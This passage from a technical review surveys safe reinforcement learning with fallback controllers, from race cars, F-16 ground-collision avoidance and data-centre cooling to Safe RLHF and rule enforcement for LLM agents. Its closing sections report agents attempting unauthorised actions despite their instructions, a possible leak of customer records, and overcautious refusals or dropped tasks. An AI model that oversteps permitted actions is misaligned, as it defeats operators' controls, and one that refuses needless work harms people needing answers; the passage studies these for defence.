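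In a second car experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on data from the real car instead of a simulator. They recorded 25,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving. The first fallback, from the simulator, drove the car during the recording, so the data came from a policy that was already fairly safe. The car again improved while staying within the limit.

### Recovery policies that only avert danger

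Unlike SOOPER's fallback, a recovery policy only has to bring the agent out of danger, for example by braking, and can be useless for the task. It is therefore often easier to write by hand.

Wendl and colleagues compared the two kinds of fallback in a Safety Gym task with the goal shrunk to half its radius, which makes it harder to find. One agent used a fallback trained on the larger goal, and another used a braking controller with SAILR's trigger. Both started learning from the policy for the larger goal and stayed within the limit, but the agent with the braking controller learned more slowly. Two other agents, one with each kind of fallback, learned from scratch, and neither succeeded within 200 episodes.

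The slower learning makes sense because a car that brakes whenever the test fails stops short of the goal, while one that switches to a cautious policy still arrives and collects data on the way. The experiment also indicates that much of the benefit of a known policy comes from using it as the starting point for learning, and only part from using it as a fallback.

### Checking a policy against several sampled models

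*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that never switches to a fallback during an episode. SBSRL samples M models of the dynamics that are consistent with prior knowledge and corrects them as data arrive. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is within a slightly lowered limit in all M models. The policy is safe in reality if at least one of the sampled models is close enough to the true dynamics.

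The policy must also visit enough uncertain states for the episode to be informative. If the safe policy with the highest reward already does so, this exploration condition has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the condition, the agent has learned enough and stops exploring.

The proof needs a great many models. The required number is at least

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n B^2/2}\big)} ,$$

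even without a further term that raises it, where n is the number of state variables and B bounds how far the true dynamics may depart from the initial model. For n = 7, B = 2 and δ = 5%, M is about 3.6 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks, and they say that the neural version does not inherit the theorems.

The experiments compared three ways of drawing the 30 models, using two simulated tasks and five seeds. Rewards are negative because the agent is penalized for every deviation from the target position.

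| Way of drawing models | Pendulum, final reward | Cart and pole, final reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before learning | −190.3 | −274.8 | None |
| Anew from the updated model in each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | Small, cart and pole only |
| Separately at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | None |

For the cart and pole, the second variant exceeded the limit of 1.5 by 0.025 on average in its worst episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.057. With five seeds, a standard deviation that large relative to the average is possible only if a single seed produced all of the excess. One run in five therefore exceeded the limit by about 0.13, or 8%, and the other four stayed within it.

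The comparison with SOOPER used neural networks and five tasks, including tasks with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models per task on recorded data and ran each with five seeds. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and reached a higher reward than the safe comparison methods, including SOOPER. A similar learner that did not account for uncertainty exceeded the limit in some tasks.

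SBSRL also ran on the race car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The cost limit was 15, which permits light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and kept the average cost within the limit. A version that averaged its cost estimates instead of checking each one had higher costs.

Each method performed best in the paper that introduced it. Four researchers worked on both papers, so SOOPER was probably set up competently in the later comparison, but no outside group has repeated that comparison. Both papers show most of their results as curves, which makes SBSRL's advantage hard to quantify.

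### When the fallback is not safe

The experiments with DOPE, SAILR and SOOPER all start from a fallback policy that is assumed to be safe. The reliability of that assumption depends on where the policy came from. If it was trained in a simulator, the simulator may have the wrong friction. If it was learned from recorded data, the data may not include the dangerous states. A hand-written braking rule may fail on a slope.

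Suppose SOOPER's fallback has an expected cost of 20 when the limit is 15. If the model is accurate, the test fails at the first step, unless changing one action brings the total below 15. The fallback then acts, and the same happens at the next step. The agent runs an unsafe policy in every episode and hardly explores, so collecting more data confirms the problem but does not solve it. OptPess-LP gets stuck in the same way when the operator is wrong about the cost of the known safe policy. If SOOPER's model underestimates the fallback's cost, the agent explores but switches to the fallback too late.

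SAILR has no such lock, because its test is relative. Its guarantee simply passes the fallback's risk on to the new policy.

SBSRL handles an unsafe starting policy best, because it uses that policy only as a source of data. In the simulated comparison, Vignola and colleagues let the data come from a policy that might break the limit, and SBSRL trained on those data before acting. Data from an unsafe policy can even help, because they include collisions the model can learn from. The method still assumes that at least one policy is safe in every plausible model at the start, and if the data are too poor for that, it has no safe policy to run.

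Several tests varied the quality of the prior knowledge without making it unsafe. Wendl and colleagues trained three fallbacks for a driving task, each cautious enough for a different gap between simulator and reality. SOOPER stayed within the limit with all three and reached about the same final reward, so excessive caution slowed learning more than it reduced final performance. Wendl and colleagues also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to the agent's commands, which were on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within the limit, although the fallbacks had been trained without disturbances.

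Both results depend on how the fallbacks were made. In the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback in many variants of the simulator and increased its safety cost wherever the variants disagreed. This gives the fallback a safety margin against unforeseen errors. A policy that was safe in one simulator but lacked this margin might have failed the same test.

### Rare crashes, long episodes and missing resets

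The race-car trials are too short to measure rare events. SBSRL ran for 225 episodes in total. Even if none of them had contained a serious crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be about 1.3% per episode. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 episodes without a crash, all under the same policy, but a learning agent's policy changes as it learns.

Averaging can also hide a rare but severe violation. In an average over 128 episodes, a single episode at ten times the cost limit raises the result by only 8% of the limit, so an agent that normally stays 10% below the limit would still meet it on average.

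The theory behind SBSRL requires lowering the cost limit by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode. With seven state variables, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 per step and a model error of 0.001, the reduction is about 2.6 for ten steps. For 100 steps it is about 265, which is more than the highest possible total cost of an episode, so no policy could meet the lowered limit. The experiments used much smaller reductions, which worked in practice.

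A fallback may also be unable to rescue the agent from its current state. SAILR assumes only that the fallback is safe from the starting state, and relies on its risk estimate to intervene before the agent gets too far away for the fallback to rescue it. SOOPER assumes that from every state the fallback's future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A cautious driver who has never been in a skid is unlikely to meet this condition at high speed. The uncertainty term should then trigger the fallback earlier, but only if the neural networks' predictions about skids differ. If the networks have all been trained on the same slow driving, they may make the same wrong prediction.

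A person put the race car back at the start after each run. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both name learning without such resets as an open problem. A limit on the car's average cost makes sense only because a car that hits a tyre in the laboratory can try again a minute later.

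## Records from deployed machines

Aircraft and cooling plants have operated with a fallback for much longer than the race car, and nobody resets them after each run. Of the machines in the table, only the cooling systems learn. The aircraft share the cooling systems' architecture, so they are evidence of what a fallback costs to build and maintain, but not of how well it restrains a learning agent.

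| Machine | What normally controls it | Does it learn? | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | A complex flight controller | No | A simpler controller based on that of the 747 |
| F-16 with ground collision avoidance | The pilot | No | One fixed escape manoeuvre |
| Google data centres | A search over actions, using neural-network predictions | Yes | The plant's earlier rules |
| Two commercial cooling plants | The same kind of search | Yes | The plant's earlier rules |

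### The Simplex design

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a complex primary controller normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller can bring it to safety, and a monitor decides which of them has control. Engineers usually focus their verification on the monitor and the backup, so they can change the primary controller without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

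*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a deployed example. Its complex controller performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of those laws.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. The states where this is possible form the recoverable region, which is at most as large as the safe set because it depends on one fixed backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching condition, in which engineers shrink the region by a margin based on the fastest rate at which the state can change and the time between checks.

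A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the primary controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres and its stopping distance grows by 1.2 metres. A monitor that checks ten times a second must therefore apply the brakes at a gap of about 43 metres, while one that checks once a second must apply them at about 74 metres.

Computing the region in advance means each check takes little computation, but this is hard for complex machines. The alternative is to simulate the backup at every step, starting from the state the proposed action would lead to. The monitor accepts the action if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain, such as a standstill. Longer simulations make the prediction more sensitive to noise. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time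 Identification* (2026) notes that precomputed conditions that are quick to check become conservative when the proofs behind them cover too small a region, and describes designs that move part of the proof to run time.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out the machinery and can make it unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, until the system has settled.

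### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

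The manoeuvre is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the manoeuvre from its current state. It compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer, and starts the manoeuvre when the two meet. On the F-16 it considers only this manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trust it more readily because it matches their training.

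Much of the design effort for Auto GCAS went into limiting when it intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt it or switch it off.

To decide when an intervention comes too early, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to start the manoeuvre in time. At the rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that an intervention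 should be "timely and aggressive", meaning that the aircraft pulls up as hard as allowed and passes as close to the ground as the buffer permits.

One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. An overcautious filter only lowers the reward in a simulator, but it can leave a real aircraft unprotected if the pilot disables it. The system therefore has a second setting for low flying, with smaller buffers that reduce needless interventions but give less protection.

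### What the count of saves can show

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, or about one aircraft a year. DefenceTalk quotes an engineer from the squadron that tested the system, who counted 34 crashes of US Air Force F-16s into the ground between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. This is not a controlled comparison, because fleets and training have changed and the saves seem to include pilots from other countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one such save.

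Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a pilot in Taiwan lost consciousness in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before calls from another pilot woke him and he recovered. If Auto GCAS had acted first, someone might have wrongly counted a save. The 1.5-second rule makes this kind of error less likely on the F-16, because a pilot has very little time left to wake up when the system acts. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, which uses a different version of the system, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

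The US Air Force Research Laboratory claims on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this type. The count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even 12 successes with no failures would be statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 78%.

Still, it is hard to doubt that Auto GCAS has saved lives, given its late trigger and the dramatic individual cases. It is less clear how well a similar fallback would work with a learning agent. A pilot usually has no reason to fly at the boundary where the system acts, but an agent that earns more reward near the boundary may go there on every flight. The fallback would then act far more often, so any flaw in it would matter more.

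The US Air Force has begun to test such agents in flight, but they are still some way from routine service. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes software that engineers trained in simulations to evade missiles and then flew on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with human pilots aboard ready to take over.

### Learning to cool data centres and buildings

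Engineers normally use fixed rules to control a cooling plant's settings, such as water temperatures and pump speeds. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learning system that replaced those rules in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict the energy use resulting from each possible action. The learning system discards actions that break the operators' constraints or that it is too uncertain about, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks this choice against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators can return to the old rules at any time.

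Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The old rules were not run at the same time for comparison, so other changes at the plants may have contributed to the drop. The operators also kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. The survey does count a successor called BCOOLER. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of BCOOLER on two cooling plants, one for a university and one for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

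BCOOLER combines a known constraint with an existing controller as its fallback. Some of its constraints apply directly to the settings, such as a minimum water temperature for a chiller. The program never generates a setting that breaks one of these, which amounts to action masking. Others apply to sensor readings that depend on how the plant responds. For these, ten neural networks predict the highest reading over the next 15 minutes, and an action passes only if

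$$\mu_c(s,a) + \sigma_c(s,a) \le \alpha ,$$

where μ_c is the average prediction, σ_c measures how much the networks disagree, and α is the limit on that reading. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F, an action passes when σ_c is 0.3 but not when it is 0.6. For a minimum limit the signs are reversed.

This test is pessimistic, like OptPess-LP's, but much less strict. Even if σ_c captured all of the prediction error and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues could accept this because these constraints, unlike a constraint against crashing, allowed small violations.

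The old controller runs the plant by default. It takes over again if BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or finds no permitted action, and staff can switch BCOOLER off. A person then has to re-enable BCOOLER.

Luo and colleagues measured the savings by having BCOOLER and the old controller run each plant on alternate days for three months. They ignored the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the constraints on sensor readings about as often as the old controller, which did not always meet them either. The engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the savings at an average plant might be larger.

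The BCOOLER trial is much better evidence than a comparison with past years, but it covers only two sites, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment had little spare capacity. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of savings between 14% and 21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. It also notes that critics faulted an earlier Google claim of 40% for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Published trials probably overstate the typical result, since managers have little reason to write papers about agents they quickly switched off.

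### Writing down 83 constraints

Before the trials, Luo and colleagues drew up 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on sensor readings, over many discussions with the building managers and Trane, which supplied the control systems. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone as formulas.

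Some constraints conflicted, so at times BCOOLER had no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the engineers discovered when they saw the old controller taking actions that were forbidden to BCOOLER. They then worked with Trane to relax these constraints. Overly strict constraints are fairly easy to find this way, because the old controller provides examples of acceptable behaviour. A missing constraint is harder to find because it goes unnoticed until the agent does something harmful.

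Luo and colleagues also considered penalizing each violation, but they found it very hard to get suitable penalty values from the managers, the same difficulty as in the two-route example.

The engineers used some of the expert knowledge to write rules by hand for how many chillers to run, rather than have BCOOLER learn this choice. A chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run requires a prediction two hours ahead. BCOOLER controlled the settings whose effects appear within 15 minutes.

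The old controller's records were poor training data, even though they covered ten times as much operation as BCOOLER's own. The controller always followed the same rules, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load rather than from the actions. The engineers wrote a few dozen tests of what each action should do, selected 50 of 176 available measurements, and finally trained only on BCOOLER's own data. BCOOLER produces about 300 records a day, so even the 130,000 trials that OptPess-LP needs in the depot example, with one state and two actions, would take more than a year.

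### Certification and upkeep

In commercial aviation, designers must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, so designers have to rely on analysis, and a neural network is very hard to analyse. BCOOLER also retrains its networks every day on the latest data, so any proof about them would soon be out of date.

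The Simplex design offers a way around this, because the proof concerns the monitor and the backup, which stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues report that the standards body ASTM has published a standard for unmanned aircraft on this basis. The proof becomes harder when a machine has several safeguards. For example, an aircraft may be about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it out of the airspace. Engineers can combine the safeguards into one system that searches for a manoeuvre satisfying both, which takes more money and time. They can also keep them separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, in which case the aircraft may leave its airspace.

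Constraints and models also need maintenance as the machine changes. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it at once after cleaning, and temperature sensors drift. In one case, water in a shared pipe could be no warmer than 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which kept the pipe at exactly 45°F and saved energy. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F and broken the limit until the networks adapted.

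Moving a proven fallback to another machine can take years. Taiwan's air force asked for Auto GCAS after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls and the system requires digital ones. According to NOWnews, the manufacturer had to develop a partly digital flight computer without precedent. Two more fatal accidents followed, in 2020 and 2022, in which pilots lost consciousness. When another F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, the system was still not installed, and the defence minister promised to equip the whole fleet by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming that crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

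## Experiments with language models and software agents

Developers of language models have no known constraint for text, because no instrument can measure whether a paragraph is harmful as a thermometer measures the water temperature in a cooling plant. They cannot list the harmful answers in advance, and a list of forbidden words would block a leaflet on poison safety along with instructions for poisoning someone.

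Refusing every request is a policy with almost no safety cost, but it earns almost no reward. The model that developers want to improve is usually helpful and sometimes harmful, so it isn't a known safe policy. Software agents are easier to constrain because a command to delete a file or refund an order has a fixed form that a program can check against a rule.

### Safe RLHF as a CMDP

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write responses that score highly. This single score has to cover both usefulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) scores the two separately, which turns the task into a CMDP where the prompt is the starting state and one response is the whole episode.

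The crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a full answer to a question about how to commit a burglary can rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which should give harmful responses a score above zero and harmless ones a score below zero. For each pair, with y₁ the more harmful response, training reduces

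$$-\ln \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) \;-\; \ln \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) \;-\; \ln \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big) , \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} ,$$

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term pushes the score of y₁ above that of y₂, and the other two push each score to the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over a fixed set of prompts and the model's responses. This is the usual CMDP problem, with R as the reward and C as the safety cost. As in PPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier adjusts the weight of the cost as training proceeds. The model can exceed the limit during training, but harmful responses at that stage reach only the scoring models and the crowdworkers.

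Alpaca-7B, a small chat model of the time, went through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. None of the seven fixed penalty weights tried, from 0.01 to 100, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the method because training three models takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chat model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

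The multiplier can also make training unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that developers deploy the last model from training, so a guarantee for the average over training is often not enough. It modifies the updates of both the model and the multiplier so that the last model provably converges.

### Errors in a learned constraint

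The proofs for shields assume that the unsafe states are labeled correctly. Safe RLHF uses a learned cost model to label responses, so errors in the model become errors in the constraint. In the third round, the model's cost had the correct sign for 85.88% of test responses. The annotators who supplied its training data agreed with each other on harmlessness 66.53% of the time.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the published cost model on new prompts. It accepted 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model. Human experts found at least 714 of the 1,000 safe, so the cost model had rejected nearly nine tenths of the safe ones. For instance, it rejected a response advising a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the cost model's sensitivity to words such as "dangerous". The gap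 may also come partly from the prompts, which were their own.

Their second explanation is that comparisons outweigh labels. Six responses to a prompt form 15 pairs but have only six labels, so the rankings could push the score of the worse of two harmless responses above zero. This explanation seems wrong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, because that loss counts both responses' labels again for every pair.

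The new cost model was trained on 2,500 responses labelled only as safe or unsafe. It accepted 786 of the same 1,000 responses, and the experts judged 72 of those (9.2%) unsafe, compared with 8.5% for the old model. The new model therefore rejects far fewer good answers, but the answers it accepts are no more likely to be safe.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 14 of their chat model's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 of the Safe RLHF model's. Human judges saw a smaller difference, preferring the new model's response for harmlessness in 59.5% of cases over 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half.

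Errors in a safety filter become more serious when a procedure selects for high reward among the responses that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a common procedure that generates N responses, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward score. If 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe response, the procedure returns an unsafe response with probability at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for one response and 63% for a hundred.

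In the experiment with adversarial prompts, a separate classifier judged 9.1% of the returned responses unsafe with N = 1 and 13.4% with N = 256. In most of the unsafe cases at N = 256, a safe response was available, but Safe RLHF's reward model, which scores only helpfulness, ranked it lower. With a different reward model and the same filter, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%, so more search does not always increase it. With a correct shield, the choice of reward model would not affect safety.

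### Limiting more than the average

Safe RLHF's cost can be negative, unlike a cost that counts crashes, so very harmless responses offset harmful ones. If 98% of responses have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of 20, the average is −0.58, which meets a limit of zero. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, and an attacker who finds one prompt that elicits harmful responses can send it every time.

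Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. Their method, RAD, sorts the responses of the new model and of a reference model by cost and compares them rank by rank. The new model's total improvement over the reference must reach a set level, and the designer can give more weight to the worst responses.

However, the constraint counts only the ranks at which the new model is better, so a model could satisfy it even if some of its worst responses became worse. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee a full reduction in risk only if no rank gets worse, and they say training typically comes close to meeting this condition.

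The table gives results for three weightings. In the same test, the cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. For the last two columns, an independent language model compared each RAD response with Safe RLHF's on a different set of harmful prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Weighting in RAD | Judged safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
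|---|---|---|---|
| All responses equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Only the worst responses | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Weight rising exponentially with cost | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The scores in the first column come from the same cost model that was used to train both RAD and Safe RLHF, so they do not measure harm that the cost model misses. RAD's advantage is smaller in the independent comparison, and for the second weighting it is within the variation between training runs. That weighting also made the model less helpful than the Safe RLHF model.

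Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address the related problem of fine-tuning for a new task damaging a model's earlier safety training. They want at most 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than 0.1, measured by the fall in the log-probability of the desired answer. Training needs a smooth quantity, so they replace the count of bad examples with a score that is never lower. With their published settings, an example that gets worse by Δ scores 10Δ, and one that improves scores zero. The constraint therefore still limits the average fall, to 0.005, but it counts improvements as zero, so they no longer offset damage on other prompts.

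To enforce it, they apply the control barrier function condition to the model's parameters and correct any training step that would break it. The guarantee requires exact values over all the safety examples, but in practice each step uses a small random sample, so violations can occur.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate limit for every training example. Its version of Llama 2 refused 99.8% of unsafe prompts. On ordinary requests, that model's answers won 45.0% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would mean no loss. These experiments all use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

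### Starting from a safe language model

RLHF normally penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, much as a cautious learning algorithm stays close to a known safe policy. In Safe RLHF, staying close to the starting point does not guarantee safety, because that starting point was Alpaca, which gave harmful responses more than half the time.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that really is safe and use its records to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. For a response y to a prompt x, with safety cost c(x, y), their method rests on the identity

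$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\!\left[ \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)}\, c(x,y) \right] .$$

If no response is more than k times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, the new policy's expected cost is at most kβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the new policy may at most double the probability of any response. Prinster and colleagues can usually be less cautious because they estimate the right-hand side from recorded data, with an allowance for the limited sample. They then reject some of the new policy's responses at random to keep the likelihood ratio under the chosen cap.

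The method cannot produce a response that the safe policy never gives, because the ratio would be infinite. A model that refuses everything is therefore useless as a starting point. In the test on medical questions, Prinster and colleagues applied only the calibration step, to limit the share of false claims in answers. They tested control of a whole policy on other tasks, including designing biological molecules.

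*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) checks the model after training. It trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the other part to compute a pessimistic bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model. The developer can then keep the old model, but this helps only if that model is safe.

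### Rules that a program checks before each action

A software agent is a language model whose output includes commands for other programs, such as a booking system. Developers often state the rules for these commands in the model's instructions. The instructions influence which commands the model proposes, but the other program may still carry out a forbidden command unless the rules are enforced. In the customer-service tests of *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents attempted actions they were not authorised to take even though their instructions contained the whole policy.

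Enforcement places a check between the model and its tools that can block proposed actions, as a shield does. In *AgentSpec* (2025), designers write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or running a different action. *ActGov* (2026) first limits the agent to the fewest permissions its task requires, then applies further rules to each command.

These checks take little time. Evaluating conditions in *AgentSpec* took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision. In its ten tests, it denied everything its rules prohibited, including access to private keys, and allowed both harmless actions. It made one mistake, denying a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. Ten tests are too few to estimate how often such a system blocks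 legitimate work.

The customer-service tests are more realistic, with hundreds of lines of policy on bookings, refunds and payments. Enforcement preserved task success and changed the mean running time by less than 7% and the mean cost of using the language model by less than 4%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions raised task success on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database. This is plausible, since a forbidden change can also be the wrong one for the customer.

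Enforced rules can still depend on a learned judgement. An airline's rule may allow a refund only for certain reasons, and a program has to extract the customer's reason from a conversation. *ActGov* lets a language model classify such details but not decide whether the action is safe, which leaves less room for error and for manipulation by text that the agent reads. But if the classification is wrong, the rule gives the wrong result every time. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines exact checks of recorded facts with a model that estimates whether an action complies, and reports any problems to the agent so that it can revise the action.

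The rules can also be incomplete. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email could leak the records by emailing them. A shield for the braking car avoids this kind of problem by using a model to compute where each action can lead. Nobody has such a model of everything connected to the internet, so designers have to foresee dangerous sequences of actions and write rules that take earlier actions into account.

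### Refusing, stopping and asking a person

When a check blocks an action, the agent needs a different action to take. A chat model can refuse, which rarely produces harmful text. But a cost model that scores only the text misses the harm a refusal does to someone who needed the answer, such as a parent asking whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests instructions that tell agents when to quit. In the stricter version, the agent must quit if it cannot rule out negative consequences for any available action. It must not quit if another action is definitely safe, or if it can first gather more information safely. These conditions are sensible, but they are only stated in the instructions, not enforced, and the agent itself judges whether they hold.

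*AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an agent as abstaining if it halts completely, but also if it finishes the safe parts of a task and refuses the rest, asks for clarification, or leaves an unresolved choice to the user. Including these alternatives avoids rewarding agents that drop a whole task because of one doubtful step.

A fallback has to work from the state in which it takes over, so stopping is safe only if the current state is safe to remain in. If an agent withdraws money from one account and a check then blocks the deposit into another, stopping leaves the money in neither account. The designer can avoid this by checking both steps before the withdrawal, or by giving the agent a tested way to reverse it.

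*Agentao* (2026) has a permission rule that allows a command, denies it or asks a person for confirmation. Asking takes time, as it does with a mentor, and the task must be able to wait for the answer. If the agent asks too often, users may approve commands without reading them or switch the check off, as pilots might have done with a ground-collision avoidance system that intervened needlessly.
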